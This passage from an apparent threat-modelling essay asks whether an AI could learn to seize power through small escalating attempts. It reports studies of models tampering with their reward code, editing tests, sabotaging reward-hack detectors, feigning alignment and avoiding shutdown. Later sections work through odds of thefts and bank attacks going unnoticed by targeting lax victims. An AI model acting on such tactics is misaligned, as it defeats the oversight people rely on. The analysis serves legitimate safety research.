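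An AI that learns from its failures by keeping notes has to reread a record of what went wrong, and for these models such a record made further errors more likely. Deleting the old answers helped, but it also removes the record the AI would need to learn from.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also add far more numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no more than six for the largest models that answered without reasoning. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake every 10,000 steps.

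These 2025 results show that an AI can accurately carry out a very long plan if somebody else supplies it and nothing changes along the way. Newer models are probably better still. The researchers also found that earlier errors caused further ones in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran the first direct test of whether minor misconduct leads to serious misconduct. They trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly bold cheating. The model could earn reward first by agreeing with a user's political views, then by praising poor work, and later by editing a checklist so that it appeared to have finished jobs it hadn't done.

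In the final task, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained the model on this task. In 32,768 attempts, it rewrote its reward 45 times (about 0.14%). In seven of those cases, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to a model that had been trained to be helpful but had not gone through the sequence. It never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. If its true rate were above 0.003%, it would very probably have done so at least once, so the sequence seems to have made tampering at least 45 times as common.

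Retraining the model not to flatter users reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Rewarding harmless behaviour throughout the sequence did not eliminate it either.

The experiment weakens the sceptic's argument from habit, because the model sometimes rewrote its own reward even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. A tendency to cheat can therefore extend to a form of cheating that is new to the AI. But tampering was rare, even though the researchers had designed tasks to encourage cheating. It also took only a few steps in a file the model could already edit, which required much less skill than a long fraud would.

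Taylor, Chua and colleagues found a wider effect with even smaller offences in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as filling a poem with words that a crude grading method rewarded. The model then cheated in new settings. It also gave some harmful advice and, in simulated conversations, tried to avoid being shut down, though its training included neither.

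### Cheating on real programming tasks

This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic tested what happens when a model learns to reward hack on tasks from the company's actual training (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*).

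The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, such as ending the program early and reporting success before the tests can find anything wrong. They then trained the model on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its behaviour got worse on every measure of misconduct the researchers used, although they had not trained it to misbehave in those other ways.

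When the researchers asked the model about its goals, its private reasoning involved pretending to share its developer's aims in about half of its responses. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its detectors were about 65% as effective as an ordinary model's.

The 12% sabotage rate is far above the 0.14% in the 2024 study, but the models and tests were different, so the two figures don't show a trend. The new study is more relevant to real training because it used real tasks, though the researchers helped the model by describing the tricks beforehand. Sabotage was also easy to attempt because the model was already working on the code. Nobody investigated the damage or changed the model's access between attempts, so the 12% measures how often the model tried but is little evidence of how long it could have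 continued.

### What reduced the spread

After ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences guide the model's answers, the model behaved well in conversations similar to those in the training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the reward hacking.

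One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on its tasks, known as reward hacking, was acceptable. The added instruction gave a reason, for example that cheating would help the researchers find faults in the tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but other kinds of misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation prompting, when training its Claude models.

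Habit alone can't easily explain this result. Training rewarded both versions of the model for the same tricks, so both should have formed much the same habits. They differed in whether their instructions made the tricks a breach of the rules. Something broader, such as a tendency to act against the developer's wishes, therefore probably spread to other situations. If so, the danger of small offences depends partly on whether the AI has reason to regard them as offences.

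Later research has mostly looked at stopping the cheating. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as highly generalisable and arranges its forms in an escalating hierarchy. The hierarchy classifies behaviour and is not evidence that a model moves from one level to the next. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that a model's internal changes drift in unusual directions when it starts to cheat. They restricted training to the directions seen in runs without cheating. On mathematical problems, this delayed the cheating and better preserved the model's ability to do the task. The delay would be enough if developers stopped training before the cheating began, but the model might still cheat in a longer run.

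A model's conduct can also change sharply from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra can also complete much longer tasks than the models METR measured in 2025, so greater competence does not have to bring worse conduct. But the test did not involve a series of increasingly serious violations, and it can't show whether Astra would still respect limits after training that rewarded it for small ones.

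## When does a small setting misrepresent a large one?

An AI can perform every step as well as it did in small trials and still fail in a larger setting, because the people, markets or machines it acts on may respond differently there. Simple arithmetic can correct for some of these differences, but others make the results of a small trial useless, or harmful if the AI relies on them.

### Correcting for a different mix

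Suppose an AI sells something by making a special offer. In trials, the offer wins 60% of impulse buyers and 5% of careful ones. In a town where 80% of customers buy on impulse, it succeeds

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%

of the time. In a town where only 10% buy on impulse, it succeeds 10.5% of the time. An AI that expected 49% everywhere would be badly wrong in the second town, although neither kind of customer behaves any differently there. If it knew the mix of customers, it could predict the 10.5% before making a single offer.

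Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this kind of correction is legitimate. They imagine a trial in Los Angeles of a treatment whose effect depends on age, and ask what the treatment would do in New York, where people in the example are older on average. Their transport formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over all groups z.

P stands for probabilities in the trial and P* for probabilities in the new setting. The outcome is y, and do(x) means someone deliberately takes action x. The formula multiplies each group's success rate in the trial by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the results.

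This works only if each group responds in the new setting as it did in the trial, and if the trial included every group. An AI that has practised only on banks with no security team has no success rate to put into the formula for banks that have one.

Choosing the wrong groups can make the correction harmful. Suppose the AI can't tell who buys on impulse but can tell who shops on a phone. In the trial, all the impulse buyers used phones and all the careful ones used computers, so the offer won 60% of phone users. In the new town, everybody uses a phone, but only half buy on impulse. Reweighting by phone use predicts a success rate of 60%, while the true rate is 32.5%.

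Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example in which researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the researchers should not adjust the result. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the researchers may need to reweight it. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers can't decide by collecting more of the same data and have to know why the two cities differ.

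### When no mix is right

The formula averages the success rates from the trial, so with rates of 60% and 5%, its prediction must lie between them. If the offer succeeds only 2% of the time in a new town, no mix of the two kinds of customer can explain the result. The customers must be responding differently than they did in the trial, perhaps because a local newspaper has warned them about the offer.

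Pearl and Bareinboim deal with such changes by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. A result from the trial can often carry over when only a few mechanisms are marked, but nothing carries over if all of them are. A sceptic could always claim that every mechanism may differ, but that would rule out learning from any experiment. To make a useful objection to incremental escalation, the sceptic therefore has to name something that changes with scale.

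### Too many people on a bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When it was crowded, it swayed sideways so much that people held on to the sides. It closed two days later.

Arup, the engineering firm behind the design, then ran a controlled test with its own employees. The firm added walkers in groups until strong swaying began rather abruptly, then quickly cleared the bridge, according to *Low Dimensional Description of Pedestrian-Induced Oscillation of the Millennium Bridge* (Abdulrehem and Ott, 2008). *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (Belykh, Jeter and Belykh, 2016) gives the critical number as about 165 walkers.

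Two of Arup's engineers explained the cause in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. A bridge normally absorbs the energy of a small sideways movement, so the movement dies away. Engineers call this damping. People walking on a moving deck push back on it with a force proportional to its speed, and on average this feeds energy into the movement. Each walker in effect cancels a little of the bridge's damping. The critical number of walkers is

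N = c / s,

where c is the bridge's own damping and s is the amount that an average walker cancels.

If N is 165, 100 walkers leave 39% of the damping in place and any swaying dies away. With 164 walkers it still dies away, though very slowly, but with 166 it grows until people can no longer walk normally. This threshold effect explains why Ingenia warns that a bridge's good record with smaller crowds is "not a guide to its future performance".

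A small trial could still have predicted the problem if an engineer had pushed the deck sideways and timed how quickly the movement died away, a measure of its damping. With 50 walkers on the bridge, about 70% of the damping would remain, and with 100, about 39%. A straight line through these two points reaches zero damping at 165 walkers. Arup did something similar in its crowd tests, the first of which had only 100 people. It measured the force that walkers exerted and used the results to calculate how many people would make a given bridge sway.

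In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue that people trying to keep their balance feed energy into the bridge even if their steps are uncoordinated, and that they fall into step later, if at all. The popular explanation is that falling into step caused the swaying. If that were right, a bridge that naturally sways once every two and a half seconds would seem safe, because hardly anyone walks that slowly. In the simulations by Belykh and colleagues, a crowd could still set such a bridge swaying. An AI that discovered a threshold by accident could similarly mistake its cause and look for the next one in the wrong place.

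Engineers could also have learned about the danger from other bridges. A German footbridge swayed strongly under 300 to 400 people in 1972, and demonstrators set a large road bridge in Auckland swaying in 1975. Few bridge engineers had heard of these cases. An AI that has read most of the engineering literature might do better than the designers did, if it recognised that a report about a road bridge in New Zealand was relevant to a footbridge in London.

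The repair itself was a successful case of incremental escalation. Arup fitted 37 dampers, which work like the shock absorbers on a car. Taylor's *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* reports that the bridge held steady under 700 people in January 2002 and under 2,000 later that month. Taylor ran the company that made the dampers, but the bridge reopened in February without trouble. The testers kept rescue boats nearby and could have stopped the swaying by telling people to stand still. Going past a threshold is much less dangerous if the agent can step back, as Waymo did by suspending its service when its cars stalled in the San Francisco power cut.

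### A new fuel

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, or 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 megatons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

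Nielsen (2026) explains the mistake in *Which Future?*. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that adds greatly to the explosion. They thought lithium-7 would do nothing, but during the explosion it also turned into tritium.

Castle Bravo was expected to be smaller than a hydrogen explosion the United States had set off in November 1952, so scale was not the problem. The earlier explosion was about 10 megatons and was fueled by liquid hydrogen rather than a lithium compound. An agent that judged each attempt only by how much bigger it was than the last would have thought Castle Bravo fairly safe.

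A much smaller experiment could have revealed the danger. The reaction requires very fast neutrons, which physicists can fire at a small sample of lithium-7 in a laboratory. But the designers had little reason to check carefully for a reaction they did not expect to matter. An agent uses its predictive model to help choose which trials to run, so an error in the model can also lead the agent to skip the trial that would correct it.

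The Castle Bravo bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, and the outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. An AI's plan could also fail by having a larger effect than intended. An AI that planned to take an amount of money too small for anyone to miss would risk being caught if it took two and a half times as much.

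### The same contract from a different employer

Kenya's government wanted to improve its primary schools by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, which schools could in principle renew only for those who taught well. Such contracts had raised test scores in earlier trials in several countries. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same results as a charity.

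Researchers randomly divided 192 schools into three groups of 64. One group got an extra teacher through World Vision, an international charity, another got one through the government on the same terms, and the third got none. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the government's schools, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero.

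Each version covered the same number of schools, so scale can't explain the gap. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of it, so reweighting by those characteristics would not have predicted the failure. The teachers hired by the government waited longer for their pay, and schools with longer delays improved less. The government also made fewer visits to check on its schools.

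Scale did play an indirect part. A few months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them at union wages. Bold and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that teachers in the government's part of the trial then stopped believing that their jobs depended on how well they taught. If so, the expansion outside the trial changed the results of a trial that was still running.

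Some versions of the contract worked much better. Where teachers got higher pay and parents had training in how to oversee them, scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because only 16 schools had this combination. The government did not use the most successful versions in its national programme.

An AI that expands its business may also have to delegate work. A single agent can run a vending machine, but a chain of shops needs staff, suppliers and probably more agents. Copies of the same model would probably interpret an instruction more consistently than Kenya's district education offices did, but the AI would have less control over how its human employees interpreted it.

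### Prices, supply and opponents

A small trial usually leaves the rest of the market unchanged, but a large programme may not. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List, formerly of Uber, gives this as one of his main reasons why successful trials disappoint when they expand. If Uber paid a hundred drivers in a large city more per ride, they would earn more. But if it raised fares across the whole city, more people would drive and passengers would take fewer rides, so every driver would wait longer between passengers. The economists Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle found roughly this pattern when they studied fare increases in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to near their old level after about eight weeks.

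A large program can also face shortages that a small trial does not. An experiment in Tennessee in the 1980s showed that young children learned more in smaller classes, and in 1996 California began to reduce class sizes across the state. The experiment had needed few extra teachers, while California needed tens of thousands within a few years. The share of teachers in the youngest classes who lacked full qualifications rose from about 2% to about 12% in two years. Smaller classes still helped, but the inexperienced teachers cancelled part of the benefit.

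Trials can also underestimate what a larger programme would achieve. List and his colleagues ran an early education programme near Chicago and found that children outside it also improved if many of their neighbours took part. Comparing participants with non-participants therefore made the programme look less effective than it was.

Market effects often build up gradually, so an agent can notice them in time if it tracks the right measure. Suppose an AI finds a stock that sells for $100 a share but is worth $102. Each thousand shares it buys adds one cent to the price it pays for every share. It starts by buying a thousand shares and doubles its purchase each time.

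| Shares bought | Profit per share | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.99 | $1,990 |
| 64,000 | $1.36 | $87,040 |
| 128,000 | $0.72 | $92,160 |
| 256,000 | –$0.56 | –$143,360 |

An AI that repeats whatever earned the most money would go from its best result to a loss larger than that gain. An AI that tracks profit per share would see it shrink at every step and could work out that it reaches zero at 200,000 shares. Smaller steps would also help, because an AI that added 10,000 shares at a time would see its total profit peak at 100,000 shares and then decline slightly, and it could stop there without any theory of prices.

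Opponents also respond to scale, but deliberately. A bank may write off a $500 loss but hire investigators over a $5 million one, just as Kenya's union organised once it faced 18,000 new contracts. Each attempt may also teach the defenders something, so an AI that has robbed ten banks could find the eleventh better protected than any it practised on. The transport formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes the population stays the same whatever happens in the trial. Opponents can misjudge scale too, as France did when it built the Maginot Line and Germany went around it. Opponents' responses are harder to forecast than a bridge's because they can choose them after seeing what the AI has done.

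### How a ship model works

Engineers nevertheless learn a great deal from small models of large things by keeping certain ratios the same at both sizes. The English engineer William Froude developed this method for ships in the nineteenth century.

A moving ship loses energy mainly by making waves and by friction with the water. The waves depend on the Froude number,

Fr = v / √(gL),

where v is the ship's speed, L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. If a model and a ship have the same Froude number, they make waves of the same shape. Friction depends on the Reynolds number,

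Re = vL / ν,

where ν measures how strongly the liquid resists flowing. If the Reynolds numbers also match, friction accounts for the same share of the resistance at both sizes.

Matching both the Froude number and the Reynolds number is impractical. Suppose a 200-metre ship travels at 10 metres per second, and its model is one twenty-fifth as long. The model has to move at 2 metres per second to match the Froude number, but at 250 metres per second, or 900 kilometres an hour, to match the Reynolds number in water. Engineers could match both at the lower speed if they had a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, but no practical liquid has a viscosity that low.

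Froude matched the waves and calculated the friction separately, using measurements he had made by towing flat planks. Suppose the model in the example meets a resistance of 100 newtons and, by a standard formula, 71 of them come from friction. The other 29 come mostly from waves and grow with the cube of the scale, so multiplying them by 25³, or 15,625, gives about 453,000 newtons for the full-sized ship. Friction grows more slowly, and the formula gives about 563,000 newtons for a ship of this size and speed, which brings the total to about 1.02 million. Multiplying all 100 newtons by 15,625 would give 1.56 million, more than 50% too high.

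Froude tested his method on a real warship, HMS Greyhound, which the Royal Navy towed at various speeds. The results agreed well with those from his model.

Model ships also have a threshold effect. Water tends to flow smoothly along the front of a small, slow model, but along a real ship it becomes turbulent almost at once, which changes the friction. Engineers therefore attach small studs or strips of sand near the model's bow to trigger turbulence. They can do this only because they know the threshold exists and which side of it the real ship will be on.

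### Knowing what changes with scale

Froude's model was useful because he had a theory of how waves and friction change with size, so he knew what to keep the same, what to measure and how to correct the rest. The bridge engineers likewise learned more from a crowd of 100 people once they thought to measure force as well as movement. These examples count against the modest version of the reply to the sceptic, in which an AI extends a habit a little further each time. A habit is built from what succeeded, without identifying which of the surrounding conditions made it succeed, so the AI can't tell when those conditions are about to change.

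The bolder version, in which small trials help the AI build a predictive model, is more plausible. The model can be quite incomplete. Arup's formula, for example, was useful while researchers were still arguing about how walkers kept their balance. An AI can sometimes do without a theory if the effect appears gradually or the AI can retreat after going too far. An AI that had to guess would do best to expand in small steps and watch for results that departed from the earlier pattern.

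Today's language models have an advantage over Froude, because textbooks already explain how a ship's resistance changes with its size. But no comparable theory exists for seizing political power. Nobody has established what would have to stay the same for taking over a town council to be a fair model of taking over a national government. An AI that practised on the council would have to guess which lessons needed correcting, and by how much.

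## Can simulation replace real attempts?

An agent can fail repeatedly in a simulation without any bank losing money or anyone calling the police, and it can start ten thousand attempts from the same point. It acts in the real world only once its simulated attempts succeed. This seems to meet both objections to incremental escalation. Outsiders would not see the failures, and the agent could practise on a whole banking system instead of one small bank, because a simulation can be as large as its builder wants.

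The proposal's weak point is the gap between simulation and reality. An agent may succeed in 90% of its simulated attempts but only 50% of its real ones. If the plan allows only one real attempt, the agent must decide whether to act using only the 90% figure.

### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

AI pilots are the strongest success so far. In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started Air Combat Evolution, a programme to develop AI for dogfights. At its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The AI had an important advantage, because the simulation provided it with its opponent's exact position.

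The move to a real aircraft took more than two years. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, when four teams loaded their AI into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage at smaller scale but skipped it, saving a year or more. At first the AI flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

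The team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account, does not specify how many of those changes corrected for the simulation, so the figure is only a rough guide to the gap between simulation and real flight. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres against an F-16 flown by a person. It then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

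Pilots on board could switch off the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has a safety trip system. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits its design with letting the team update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. The flights show that an AI trained in simulation could safely fly a fighter close to another aircraft. But the Air Force did not disclose who won, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, so the flights don't show that the AI was still better than a human pilot.

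In tests in April 2026, the AI steered the X-62A towards other aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor, without a simulator supplying their positions (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The tests included 27 interceptions in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take control by flipping a switch. Tests with several aircraft at longer range are due to follow. James Valpiani, who was then managing the work, said "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone could trust such an AI in a real war.

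In this case, simulation let the AI start its real attempts at a much higher level of skill, but it did not replace them. People then raised the difficulty in stages. Six years after winning in the simulator, the AI still flies with a pilot ready to take over.

### Why flying is an easy case

Engineers have long understood the physics of flight and have measured how the F-16 behaves since the 1970s. The same control input at the same speed and altitude produces nearly the same turn every time, and a bad turn shows up within seconds. Even a cunning opponent can't turn more tightly than its aircraft's wings allow. The equations of flight also hold for manoeuvres that no pilot has ever flown, so a simulation can reward them correctly.

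Nobody has equations like these for human behavior. An official who is offered a bribe may take it, refuse it or report it, and the choice may depend on what happened to a colleague last year. To rehearse a political plan, an AI would need simulated people, and researchers now mostly use language models to play them.

### How well can language models predict people?

Language models are quite good at predicting averages. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions.

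Newer models can also forecast the results of field experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies whose results came out only after the models' training data ended. Across 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The model's stated uncertainty was about right. But a few papers with large misses accounted for much of the remaining error, and a large miss can't be averaged out when a plan allows only one real attempt. People in these studies also had little reason to try to defeat the researchers.

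Predicting a particular person is much harder. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers were also more rational than those of the people they copied. An AI with tools like these could predict how a crowd would tend to act but would struggle to predict whether one guard would open a door.

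Small groups often make high-stakes decisions. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated people, mainly using the older model GPT-4o. The simulated people matched the direction of the human results in all three experiments when they decided alone, and in five of six comparisons when they deliberated as equals or advised a leader. A coin toss would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, so the evidence on groups is encouraging but limited.

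Most plans also depend on conversations, in which each side reacts to the other. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They volunteered all their information early and seldom objected when the AI agent serving them made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. On an index of realism from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. Except among OpenAI's models, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

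Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so an AI couldn't correct its simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated customers also rarely objected, so an AI that rehearsed a fraud on them would underestimate how often real people object.

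### War games without people

War games are closer to the kind of strategy the sceptic has in mind. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), human experts and language models played the same two-move game. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds, and how aggressive they were depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

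In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 longer games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each model forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

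Real leaders have behaved very differently. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Payne points out that there have been few comparable crises, so the real taboo against using them may be weaker than it looks. But the tournament had no human players, and Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

The games also show how a rehearsal can mislead. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six of eight when there was a deadline. In two of the deadline games, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's habit of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The deadline games used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Either way, an agent that had practised only in games without deadlines would have learned to expect GPT-5.2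 to give way.

### Learning the simulation's mistakes

An agent that trains in a simulation learns whatever the simulation rewards, even when those rewards are unrealistic. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, for this. They note that its suppliers, played by a language model, can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. For example, an agent might offer to buy a million cans next month in return for half-price cans today. A simulated supplier might agree without the deposit a real one would want, and training would then strengthen the habit of making such promises.

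In their own simulated company, Chen and colleagues mostly used explicit rules instead. A customer subscribes only if the product's quality is above that customer's minimum for the price, whatever the agent says. The agent therefore can't win customers by persuasion alone, but a rule can also be wrong, and an agent can exploit that too.

Searching harder can make the problem worse. Suppose 99 in 100 of the plans an agent might try work 60% of the time, and the simulation rates them correctly. The other 1 in 100 exploits a fault in the simulation, so it is rated 95% likely to succeed but works only 5% of the time. The agent picks the plan with the highest rating, so the more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that exploits the fault.

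| Plans tried | Chance of picking a faulty plan | Average success in simulation | Average success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 82% | 25% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5% |

Simulation is attractive mainly because an agent can fail thousands of times without real consequences, but those repeated attempts also let it find and exploit the simulator's faults. As it practises more, its simulated results improve while its chances of succeeding in reality get worse.

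Engineers who train robots reduce this risk by varying the simulation, for instance by changing the friction of the floor between attempts. A plan that depends on one fault then fails in the other versions. This doesn't help if every version has the same fault. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated customers and other users for twelve industry partners. They repeated some of the tests with three different models, and the main conclusions mostly agreed. But language models tend to be too cooperative when they play customers, so their agreement may only mean that they share a fault.

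In one of the twelve cases, the researchers compared two revisions of a contract letter. Simulated clients with detailed descriptions accepted the first 17 percentage points more often, but without the descriptions they accepted the second about 16 points more often. The instructions differed in other ways too, so the missing descriptions may not be the only cause of the reversal. The researchers present their results as hypotheses to test on real people.

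### A simulation is a predictive model

To teach an agent a new strategy, a simulation must predict roughly what would happen if the agent tried it, so it is a predictive model outside the agent. Anyone who answers the sceptic by pointing to simulation therefore accepts that an unprecedented plan needs foresight, and relies on the simulation instead of the agent to provide it.

A simulation can supply the history of reward that an unprecedented plan otherwise lacks. An AI pilot could react to each position out of habit, without predicting where a turn would lead, because the simulator calculated the results of turns during training. The sceptic could therefore take little comfort from proof that an AI had no predictive model of its own if somebody had trained it in a good one.

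A developer could easily supply the simulation, since developers already train and test AI on simulated companies. Other firms sell simulated people, including Simile, a start-up that recently raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. Zhu, Hou and their co-authors released their software for running such tests as open source. None of these suppliers would need to intend any harm, because a simulation of how customers respond to a price rise could also help someone plan a fraud.

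The AI might also write its own simulation. The strongest agents in Chen and colleagues' simulated company wrote code that forecast cancellations, payments and future cash under different scenarios. An agent that can do this reliably has a predictive model, so the sceptic's premise is false for that agent.

The sceptic's doubt about whether an AI could foresee an unprecedented event applies equally to a simulation of it, because whoever builds the simulation has to predict something that has never happened. In *General Social Agents* (2025), researchers tuned simulated players to match people's choices in a game of strategy, checked them on related games, and only then used them to predict play in new ones. All of the games drew on the same kind of reasoning, so evidence from the old games was relevant to the new ones. Coups and bank runs offer some evidence about how people would respond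 to an AI seizing power, but none of them involved an AI taking over.

An agent trained in a flawed simulation can't discover the flaws by practising there. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that an agent that became good at enough varied goals in a simulation would learn a model of the simulation, including its mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires comparing the simulation with real events. The X-62A team could make that comparison over 21 flights, with a pilot ready to take over. An AI planning to seize power could check some of its assumptions against history, but it would have to test the rest on real people, who might notice.

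## Would failed attempts be noticed and acted on?

An AI that practises on real targets risks discovery with every attempt. If people notice each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that n attempts all go unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 2%, an AI has about a 36% chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed and a 2% chance of making 200. Learning without foresight can take far more than 200 attempts. The simulated organisation that Denrell and colleagues studied made more than 1,000 moves on average before its first success. At the same d, an AI would have about a one in 600 million chance of making 1,000 attempts unnoticed.

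### When the risk changes

Larger attempts are usually easier to notice. Suppose an AI steals $1,000 and then doubles the amount with each theft, and the chance that anyone notices also doubles, from 0.1% for the first theft to 51.2% for the tenth. The AI has a 77% chance of going unnoticed through the first eight thefts, which total $255,000, but only a 28% chance through all ten. If it needed three tries at each size to learn what works, the chance that all 30 thefts would go unnoticed would be about 2%.

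The AI might also get better at hiding, and some targets watch more closely than others. The table shows how much this could matter over 200 attempts.

| Chance of notice per attempt | Chance that 200 attempts all go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 2% every time | 2% |
| 2% at first, falling by a fiftieth after each attempt | 37% |
| 0.1% at lax targets and 3.9% at strict ones, with a random choice each time | 2% |
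| The same targets, but the AI picks one kind at random and stays with it | 41% |
| The same targets, but the AI uses only lax ones | 82% |

To get better at hiding, the AI has to learn which of its attempts were noticed, but a bank that is watching an intruder has good reason not to reveal it. Finding lax targets is easier. An AI could do it without any foresight by returning to targets where it had faced no bad consequences, though practice on lax banks may not prepare it well for strict ones.

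Attempts may not be independent either. The UK's AI Security Institute reviewed 122 test runs from a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, of an agent going beyond the limits of the test. Most were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If a monitor had a 10% chance of catching each of 19 independent acts, it would catch at least one 86% of the time. If the acts were so closely connected that the monitor had only three independent chances, this would fall to 27%.

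However, an investigator who finds one act in a connected series can usually trace the rest. A bank that catches a thief will search its records for earlier thefts. Similarly, an AI's attempt that went unnoticed in March may be discovered after another is caught in June. The formula leaves this out, so it overstates the AI's chances.

### The least patient of a thousand AIs

If many AIs are plotting, people need to catch only one to learn of the danger. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), the blogger titotal argued that the most overconfident AI would give the others away. The title refers to a video-game player who charges at the enemy while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.

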